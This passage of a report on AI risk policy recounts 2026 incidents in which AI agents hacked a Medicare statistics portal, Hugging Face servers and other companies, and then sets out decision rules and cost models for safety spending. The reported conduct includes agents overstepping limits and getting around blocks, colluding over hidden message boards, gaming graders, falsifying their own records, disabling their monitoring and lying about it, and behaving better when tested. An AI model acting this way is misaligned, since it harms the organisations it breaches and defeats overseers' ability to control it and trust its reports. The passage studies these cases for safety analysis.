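Rapid progress could also make the tests less informative. Suppose a model follows the rules whenever it recognises a test and breaks them 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of its tests, its measured rate of rule-breaking is 2.5 per cent. If its successor recognises 95 per cent of tests and breaks the rules 10 per cent of the time otherwise, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent, even though the model breaks the rules twice as often outside tests. AISI warns that its other methods, which combine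 human review with automated monitoring, may also become less effective as models improve.

No experiment has shown these failures growing into a catastrophe. In the live-internet runs, the agents were pursuing the task AISI gave them, and none tried to break out of their isolated environment. Ordinary caution was enough to stop the worst attempts, but AISI judged the margin narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably hold against a more capable agent.

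## Unauthorised actions by AI agents on real systems in 2026

AI agents acted on real systems without permission several times in 2026, including during AISI's live-internet runs. Agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also got into the computers of companies and, in one case, a government agency. Developers were testing or training most of these agents at the time, and several breaches went unnoticed for weeks or months.

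### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, OpenAI gave an unreleased agent a research question about public medical spending in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages released in November, reports that the agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal had blocked some of the agent's requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "found a way around those blocks".

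The government rated the impact as low. The agent read some internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

Detection took much longer than the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that government systems missed it and that Albanese said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching its records of past training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. They took the portal offline on 15 September.

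Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that it might never have come to light without the email. The deputy prime minister had said in September that contacts with three other government sites looked entirely normal, but by the hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government sites. Some of that data was not public.

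OpenAI said its models were looking up answers and "took actions we did not intend". This does not explain why an agent with a research question resorted to hacking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Each task asked an agent to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the tasks, and that many of these are probably impossible to solve in the intended way.

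OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how agents with impossible tasks found they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

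The agents were trying to pass the test. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but in their written reasoning they assumed that a grader would check their method and reject any shortcut. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about this grader. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

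They got in with login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, gained administrator control over part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the police and the public without knowing whose agents were responsible. It shut the agents out on 13 July. Most had already stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, 12 days after they first reached the internet. Other agents, which were taking over parts of OpenAI's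 own research systems, triggered the alert that led to the discovery.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the software store, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it.

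OpenAI closed that route and replaced the store, which erased the message board. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had a new board and a new way onto the internet.

This was a loss of control in the broad sense, because OpenAI could not stop agents whose activity it had not noticed. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. But it also found that training had encouraged the behaviour. Some agents had earned rewards for cheating or tampering with the systems around them, and such tampering became more common during one training run of the research model.

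### Breaches by Anthropic's and Google's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. All six were hacking exercises run with Irregular, a company that builds such tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

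| Model | Runs | What it did | Its response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the target was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Suspected that the internet was real, then talked itself out of it |
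| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 had poor reasons for thinking it was in a simulation. It took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same kind of convenient reasoning in the AISI runs.

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and told Irregular and the affected organisations four days later. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. OpenAI has described a similar case in Irregular's test environment, in which an OpenAI model reached the internet through a misconfigured connection and used a basic weakness to get into a website.

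Google's Gemini also gained access to the systems of three real companies during a hacking test in May, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The report says this is considered the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach happened a month before.

### Ordinary failures, or agents exceeding their authority

Anthropic thinks its own incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the program that runs a model as an agent, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and expects better monitoring and containment, and further alignment work, to overcome the problem.

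Others have described the Hugging Face break-in similarly. Willison files it under "accidental cyberattacks". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

Many of the facts support this reading. The agents were helped by open connections, weak passwords and exposed login details, and staff failed to act on alerts. Ordinary repairs also seem to help. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. By October, OpenAI was monitoring training runs in real time, and it warned the government of New South Wales about a new breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI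 admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get. Her report with Wijk and Greenblatt found that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

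At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in small trials. Their reasoning was always about fooling the automatic grader, never the human staff. That is less alarming than a plan to deceive people, but falsified records would also mislead anyone who used them to supervise an agent.

The Medicare case is also hard to explain as a test that went wrong. Nobody had asked that agent to hack anything, and the portal's refusals marked the limits of its permission. Configuration doesn't fully explain Anthropic's incidents either. An open connection let Opus 4.7 reach a real company, but that doesn't explain why the model continued after it had identified the company as real in its reasoning.

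Neither reading requires the models to have ambitions of their own. AISI attributed its own agents' conduct to persistence at the assigned task, and the same could be true here. The readings differ in practice on how to prevent the next case. If these were ordinary failures, developers mainly need to close the gaps the agents used. But if training has produced agents that treat limits as obstacles, they will tend to look for other gaps.

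In early July, the agents found a new route within about a day of the restart, which supports Cotra's position. The hundredfold reduction supports Anthropic's position, because it came from changing how the models behaved rather than from blocking a route. However, OpenAI designed that experiment after the event and used the same set of tasks, so it provides little evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere.

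Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents share what they find. A single agent found both the login details and the first way into Hugging Face, and hundreds of others then built on its work. Suppose a developer runs *n* agents and each has an independent chance *s* of making such a discovery. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If each of 10,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of making a discovery, at least one almost certainly will. If the developer cuts each agent's chance to one in 100,000, the chance of at least one discovery is still about 10 per cent. Preventing agents from communicating is therefore important in its own right, and is an ordinary security measure.

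Anthropic's reading fits most of what happened in its own tests, since a closed connection would have prevented all three incidents. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases give more support to Cotra's reading. OpenAI is acting on both readings by tightening its security and changing how it trains models.

### What the disclosed cases leave out

Outsiders know about most of these cases because a developer chose to disclose them. In one exception, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a little-used German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not made the episode public. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted directions to a backup page, according to Fortune (2026).

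*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since adopted a disclosure framework and that its first reports covered six more incidents. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's review covers runs going back to November 2025. The rising number of cases therefore partly reflects a more thorough search and does not show that agents were misbehaving more often.

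Outside scrutiny has been limited. OpenAI decided which questions and dates Wijk and colleagues could examine, and excluded the later break-in to its own systems. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long records, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Nobody has established whether the agents in the Hugging Face case would have done something worse in other circumstances, which METR has said a full investigation would also examine, according to The Decoder.

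Nobody has published a count of everything AI agents do, so their overall failure rate cannot be calculated. Anthropic found one breach in about 23,500 test runs. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 live-internet runs, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is much higher partly because it gave every run internet access and counted lesser violations as well as break-ins.

Most of the agents were running without the safeguards that companies put on their products, but there is some evidence of less serious incidents in everyday work. TechRadar's *Des agents d'OpenAI ont désactivé leurs protections, puis l'un d'eux a menti* reports that two OpenAI agents switched off their safety monitoring during ordinary programming tasks after misreading their instructions, and that one later told researchers it had not. OpenAI does not yet know whether the cause was harmless over-persistence or a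 tendency to avoid monitoring.

The damage in all these cases was recoverable, but that is weak evidence about the worst that could happen. The Medicare agent did little harm partly because the portal held only aggregate statistics. Similar access to a system holding patient records or controlling a power station could have had much worse results. At Hugging Face, the agents were looking for information about a test, and wider damage would not have helped them get it. These cases cannot rule out a far worse outcome with other aims or targets, but they do not show that one is likely.

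### If progress stops

The Medicare, Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google break-ins all involved models that existed by July 2026, so the problem would remain even if AI capability stopped improving. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. It was already on sale, though OpenAI ran the agents in the attack with reduced safeguards. Several of the breaches needed only basic techniques, and wider use would give agents more chances to repeat them.

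The cases therefore show that *B*, the benefit of preventing harm from existing systems, is greater than zero, but not that it is large. The known losses are modest, while OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on searching its old records. But the precautions that Anthropic lists as missing were much simpler: checking whether a test machine could reach the internet, watching the logs during the run, and telling the model which systems it was allowed to attack. Such precautions would be worth taking even if AI never improved again. In that case, the argument for more expensive research into why training produces such behaviour would be less certain, because it would depend on how much of the problem remained after developers had taken the simple precautions.

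## Rules for deciding without agreed probabilities

Governments have to decide how much safety work to fund while experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe. Decision theorists have several rules for such choices, but the rules can conflict, so two governments with the same evidence can reach opposite decisions.

### An invented example

Suppose a government can wait, which means doing no safety work; prepare, which means funding safety work while companies continue developing AI; or restrict the development and use of more capable systems. The table shows the loss from each choice in three futures, which differ in how AI would develop without restrictions. The numbers are invented and in arbitrary units.

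| Choice | Plateau | Continued progress | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Prepare | 2 | 4 | 400 |
| Restrict | 350 | 300 | 100 |

Preparing causes a loss of 2 units. If progress continues, it also prevents most of the ordinary harm, which would otherwise be a loss of 10. Restricting causes very large losses in the two milder futures, because people give up useful technology to avoid a disaster that would not have happened. The example assumes that superhuman AI would be disastrous without preparation, which many people dispute.

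Three common rules give the results below. A lower figure is better in every column.

| Choice | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 54.5 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Prepare | 22.8 | 400 | 300 |
| Restrict | 315 | 350 | 350 |

### Expected value

If the three futures have probabilities of 50, 45 and 5 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is

0.5 × 0 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 54.5.

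The same calculation gives an expected loss of 22.8 units for preparing and 315 for restricting, compared with 54.5 for waiting, so under this rule the government should prepare. Of the 54.5 units lost by waiting, 50 come from the future with a 5 per cent chance. The rule's main weakness under deep uncertainty is that its result depends heavily on the probability people can least agree on.

Another objection is that an average is a poor guide to a gamble that people take only once. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares talk of extinction odds to venture capital, where investors fund ten start-ups because one might make a fortune. An investor who makes many bets can expect gains on some to offset losses on others, but humanity could not recover from extinction. Defenders of expected value reply that the rule doesn't depend on repetition.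 They derive it from conditions for consistent choice, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

If nobody knows the probabilities, the government could treat all three futures as equally likely. Preparing would then have the lowest expected loss, about 135, compared with 250 for restricting and 337 for waiting. But the result depends on how people divide up the futures. Suppose an adviser splits superhuman AI into three versions, in which it arrives suddenly, gradually or in secret, with the same losses in each. Superhuman AI now makes up three of the five equally likely futures. Restricting then has the lowest expected loss, 190 compared with 241 for preparing, even though there is no new evidence about AI.

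### The worst case

The worst-case rule uses no probabilities. The government finds the largest loss each choice could bring and takes the choice with the smallest one. Economists call this maximin, because it maximises the minimum benefit. Here the government would choose restricting, because its worst loss is 350, compared with 400 for preparing.

Under this rule, the government would restrict AI even if superhuman AI had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being developed. It would accept a loss of 350 in a plateau, where preparing would mean a loss of 2, to avoid a possible loss of 400 in a future that would almost certainly not happen. The choice is also fragile, because the rule would favour preparing if the loss from restricting in a plateau were 401 instead of 350.

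### The largest regret

Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the smallest loss possible in the same future. If AI plateaus, a government that restricted it loses 350 when it could have lost nothing, so its regret is 350. If superhuman AI arrives, a government that only prepared loses 400 when it could have lost 100, so its regret is 300. Under the regret rule, the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is preparing.

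This rule takes account of wasted precautions as well as disasters, but it has a strange flaw, which is that adding an option nobody would take can change the decision. Suppose an official adds a total ban on AI, with losses of 900 in a plateau, 850 with continued progress and zero in the superhuman future. The ban has a maximum regret of 900, so the government rejects it. But the smallest loss in the superhuman future is now zero, which raises the regret of preparing to 400. The maximum regret of restricting is still 350, so the government now restricts. A campaigner could therefore influence the decision by adding a hopeless proposal to the list.

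### How precise the probabilities need to be

Suppose the only possible futures are a plateau and superhuman AI, and let *p* be the probability of superhuman AI. The expected loss is 1,000*p* from waiting, 2 + 398*p* from preparing and 350 − 250*p* from restricting. Preparing beats waiting once *p* exceeds about 0.33 per cent, and restricting beats preparing once *p* exceeds about 53.7 per cent. Officials who agree only that *p* is between 1 and 20 per cent can therefore agree to prepare.

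They also have to know how well preparation works. The next table varies only the loss that remains in the superhuman future after preparation.

| Loss remaining after preparation | Preparing beats waiting above | Restricting beats preparing above |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.33% | 53.7% |
| 700 | 0.66% | 36.7% |
| 900 | 2.0% | 30.3% |
| 990 | 16.7% | 28.1% |

If preparation reduces the loss only from 1,000 to 990, it makes sense only when *p* is between about 17 and 28 per cent. Officials whose estimates of *p* range from 1 to 20 per cent can then no longer agree on whether to prepare, even though their estimates haven't changed. The decision depends as much on how well preparation works as on the probability of the danger. Andrew Ng's 2015 objection concerned the loss that remains despite preparation.

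When preparation is ineffective, the regret rule can favour restricting AI rather than waiting. In the original example with three futures, it does so if the remaining loss is 990, because the regret from preparing then rises to 890. Someone who thinks safety research is hopeless and wants to avoid large regrets therefore has a reason to hold AI back.

### Precaution against catastrophe

Many treaties and statutes contain a precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires governments to act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". One example is arsenic in drinking water, where scientists disputed the danger of low levels but the worst case was more than 100 deaths a year. Applied to AI, the principle rules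 out waiting, because AI might become superhuman, and also rules out restrictions, because people would lose benefits if its capability plateaued.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a narrower version for extreme harms, giving three reasons to take precautions against the worst case. First, people sometimes underrate the expected value of avoiding catastrophic losses. Second, politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. Third, some dangers involve uncertainty in Knight's sense, where nobody can state the odds. Only the third reason calls for a rule other than expected value, since the first two concern people who calculate badly or act too late.

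Sunstein is wary of extending the worst-case rule to regulation in general. Sunstein (2019), in *Maximin*, calls it a terrible idea for most regulation, because it is likely to leave people worse off. He sees a case for it in four situations:

- The worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely.
- The worst outcome is unlikely, but so bad that preventing it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.
- Very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, a pattern that statisticians associate with "fat tails".
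- Nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes.

In the first two situations, officials can use expected value and reach the same answer. In the fourth, Sunstein says only that the rule may make sense. His article *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible case, lists three problems with eliminating the worst outcome. This may impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits or "miracles", or create new dangers whose probability is equally unknown.

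To add the problem of lost miracles to the example, suppose superhuman AI might instead go well and cure most diseases, a gain of 2,000 units if the government waits, 1,900 if it prepares and 200 if it restricts. The worst-case rule still favours restricting, because it ignores these gains and the worst losses are unchanged. Under the regret rule, restricting would carry 1,800 units of regret if AI went well, the difference between its gain and the gain from waiting.

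Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues for a less drastic precaution: regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For example, a government might prepare now and restrict AI only if tests show that superhuman AI is close. Suppose this policy loses 2, 4 and 150 units in the three futures. Its expected loss is 10.3, its worst loss is 150 and its largest regret is 50, so it does better than the original choices under all three rules.

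Those figures assume perfect tests. If the tests miss the danger, the loss in the superhuman future returns to 400 or more. If false alarms trigger lasting restrictions one time in ten in each of the two milder futures, the expected loss rises from 10.3 to about 41, which is worse than simply preparing. A quick way of lifting mistaken restrictions would reduce that loss. Experiments show that some models behave better when they recognise a test, so a government relying on this policy has to fund good tests as well as the power to restrict.

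Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. They recommend the same approach for advanced AI, but developers can't yet give such guarantees because nobody fully understands how the trained models work. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe.

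### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a five-step method called robust decision making for long-term problems such as water supply and climate change. They start with the policies and look for the conditions in which each would fail, whereas analysts usually predict the future first and then choose the best policy for it.

1. The parties to the decision list their goals, the available policies and the uncertain factors, and analysts build a model that connects them.
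2. The analysts run the model for each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain factors.
3. They search the results for the combinations of factors that make a policy miss its goals.
4. They compare the policies and ask how likely the bad combinations would have to be before a different policy became the better choice.
5. They improve the weak policies, often by adding a trigger for changing course, and test them again.

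The table of thresholds above is a small version of steps three and four, with two uncertain factors, the chance of superhuman AI and the loss that remains after preparation. Preparing does badly when it achieves little, and when superhuman AI is more likely than not. Two advisers who disagree about the chance of superhuman AI can see whether their disagreement affects the decision, and may find they should be studying how well the safety work succeeds.

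The method still requires someone to judge what counts as an acceptable result. If a loss of 400 is acceptable, preparing and restricting are both robust in the example. If the limit is 300, none of the three original choices passes, and the government has to look for a better policy or accept a higher limit. The answer also depends on which futures the analysts include, which is why the British health department's omission of Open Frontier mattered.

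AI lacks the tested models that analysts have in other fields. Planners who used the method on the Colorado River had decades of flow records and a detailed model of its reservoirs. For AI, supporters of the method have sketched an agent-based model, a simulation in which companies, regulators and users each follow simple rules and respond to one another. They would use an optimisation program to look for policies that do well across many simulated futures. This is a research proposal and has no results that a government could use. A simulation of a race between AI companies would contain its builders' guesses about how companies behave and how control fails, and running it ten thousand times would not make those guesses more accurate.

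Even so, a ministry can use the method without a large simulation. It can list its options, vary the few assumptions that matter most and see which change the decision.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Expected value is an unreliable guide when a probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. In a puzzle that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. Even if you put the chance that the promise is true at one in a trillion, the stranger can raise the reward until handing over the wallet has positive expected value. A person who follows expected value strictly therefore seems bound to give in to anyone who promises enough. The puzzle is named after Blaise Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes belief in God a good bet.

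Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bargains fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that refusing them has consequences that are even harder to accept. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain why in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, using the story of a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, and most people would accept. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

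Each swap looked sensible, but the final result looks absurd. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of choice is one of three unattractive kinds. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something vastly better. A timid theory allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under the third kind, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

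Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), accepts a form of timidity, arguing that people may treat a sufficiently small probability as zero. He puts his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. This deals with the mugger, but any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and whether a danger falls below it can depend on how people divide the danger up. Suppose an official ignores every probability below one in 10,000. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening and the official splits it into 200 equally likely versions, each has a chance of one in 20,000, so the official ignores the whole 1 per cent. A sensible version of the rule must group similar outcomes before discounting any.

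Critics often treat AI risk as a case of Pascal's mugging. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends very low estimates and suggests that a political campaign for Pascal's original wager "might be more honest" than the one about AI. It also quotes an opponent, Neel, a self-described firm atheist who would not put the chance of changing his mind after long thought as low as 10⁻²⁰. His remark is a reason to distrust extreme estimates in either direction, because few people can justify that much confidence about a question nobody can test.

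Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are far above the range in which these puzzles arise. The median superforecaster's estimate for this century is above 2 per cent. One in a million is near the bottom of the range of individual forecasts for extinction, and it is still two billion times Monton's threshold. People buy insurance and build flood defences against dangers far less likely than 2 per cent a century.

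Safety work can still reduce the risk by very little, however, especially if it is a single project. Suppose a worldwide programme would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand, and a single grant pays for a hundred-thousandth of the programme. The grant's share of the reduction is one in 100 million. Every other grant of that size has the same small share, and together they produce the full reduction, so the fair test is whether the whole programme is worth its cost.

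The argument does become Pascalian if its supporters have no good reason to think the work helps and instead count trillions of possible future people. An estimate of one in 10¹⁵ for the benefit of a research project is little more than a guess, and a large enough imagined population can make any such guess look decisive. Supporters of cheap precautions don't need those numbers. They can point to harm to people now alive and to a reduction in risk that experts can at least examine.

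### Cowen, Alexander and radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, thinks the future of AI is too uncertain for anyone to calculate, but draws the opposite conclusion from advocates of precaution. He points out that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He also thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they debate the future, because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to explain how a changed society would hold together. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave a higher probability of disaster when the question named a cause, which offers some support for this view.

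Cowen concludes that society "should take the plunge". In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) also says that worried people are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander estimated the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 per cent. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, says Alexander's published estimates range from one in five to one in three.

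To show the fallacy in Cowen's argument, Alexander imagines that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, and that uncertainty would not reassure people. Alexander then considers three ways to rescue the argument.

Cowen might mean that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so people should start from a very low probability. Alexander replies that the answer depends on which comparison people choose. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since farming began, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species descended from an earlier human-like one, and says the newer species wiped out the older one every time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

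Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has about a 1 per cent chance. Alexander points out that anyone could lower the figure further by inventing more outcomes, such as aliens coming to hand out gingerbread. Or Cowen might think a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with doctors who, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as evidence that the virus didn't spread that way.

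Alexander is right that ignorance cannot show that AI is safe, but his own advice has a similar weakness. He says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. That would give "AI will kill everyone" a 50 per cent chance. But someone equally ignorant about three outcomes, such as extinction, lasting subjection and a good future, would give each about 33 per cent. The probability depends on how people divide up the possibilities, as it did with the hundred outcomes. Alexander does say that any figure other than 50 per cent needs a specific argument behind it, and that argument is what has to persuade people.

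Cowen's best reply is in a passage that Alexander left out when he quoted the essay. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that nobody has the choice of staying safely on the ground. In his view, American dominance abroad and the absence of radical technological change kept life fairly predictable for most living Americans. Both are ending, he argues, so there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". A country that holds back AI will still face upheaval, perhaps without the new medicines or the protection against other dangers that AI might bring, and China might build the most powerful systems instead.

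This is a much better argument than the one Alexander attacked, because it doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. It is a reminder that restricting AI also leads to an uncertain future, which is one of the problems Sunstein identified. But it is hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism. Cowen expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably and American leadership in AI to matter a great deal. Both are predictions about the medium-term effects of a radical technology, and if nobody can make such predictions, he can't use them to justify going ahead.

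Cowen also argues against slowing or stopping AI, but not against safety work. He supports alignment research and has funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. In the invented example, he would prepare. He and Alexander agree on preparing but disagree about whether to restrict AI as well.

### Whether markets could supply the odds

More recently, Cowen has challenged people who expect catastrophe to bet on it. If they are right, fear should affect financial markets before the disaster arrives, so they could make money and gain credibility. Market prices might then supply the probabilities that experts cannot agree on.

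Market prices reflect some of the milder dangers of AI. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that worries about AI-enabled hacking have helped more than double the share price of the security company CrowdStrike in six months. But it argues that nobody can hedge against extinction, because neither party would be alive to settle the bet. Insurers have so little evidence for pricing even lesser harms that an industry standards body, the Insurance Services Office, has issued a template excluding damage caused by generative AI from many claims.

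Share prices are also a poor guide to whether investors fear AI or are optimistic about it. The newsletter Slow Boring points out that, for an investor, the opposite of worrying about AI safety is thinking that AI is a bubble. Someone who expects powerful, dangerous AI may buy the same shares as someone who expects powerful, helpful AI. High prices for AI companies are therefore evidence about capability but provide little evidence about control.

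### Whether restriction is available

Every rule above assumes that the government can carry out its choice. When a friend asked Cowen in summer 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered, "Not much." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would probably not be enough.

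Whether a policy would work can matter more than which rule is used to choose it. Suppose the government in the example restricts AI at home but a rival country builds superhuman AI anyway, so the loss in that future falls only from 1,000 to 900. Restricting is then worse than preparing in every future, so all three rules favour preparing. If an international agreement brought the loss back down to 100, the worst-case rule would favour restricting again.

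## Economic models of how much to spend and how fast to go

The losses in that example were invented. A few economists and philosophers have tried the same calculation with dollars and years of life, to work out how much a country should spend on safety and how long it should wait before using very powerful AI.

### What a small risk to everyone is worth

US government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They infer the figure from what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or the extra wages they accept for slightly increasing it. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

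Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to extinction. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Avoiding that risk is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year. Jones gives this as about 5 per cent of GDP, though it is nearer 6.

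Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent was the right amount. The comparison shows how much people will give up when frightened, but it leaves out how many deaths the lost activity prevented.

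### Jones's model of safety spending

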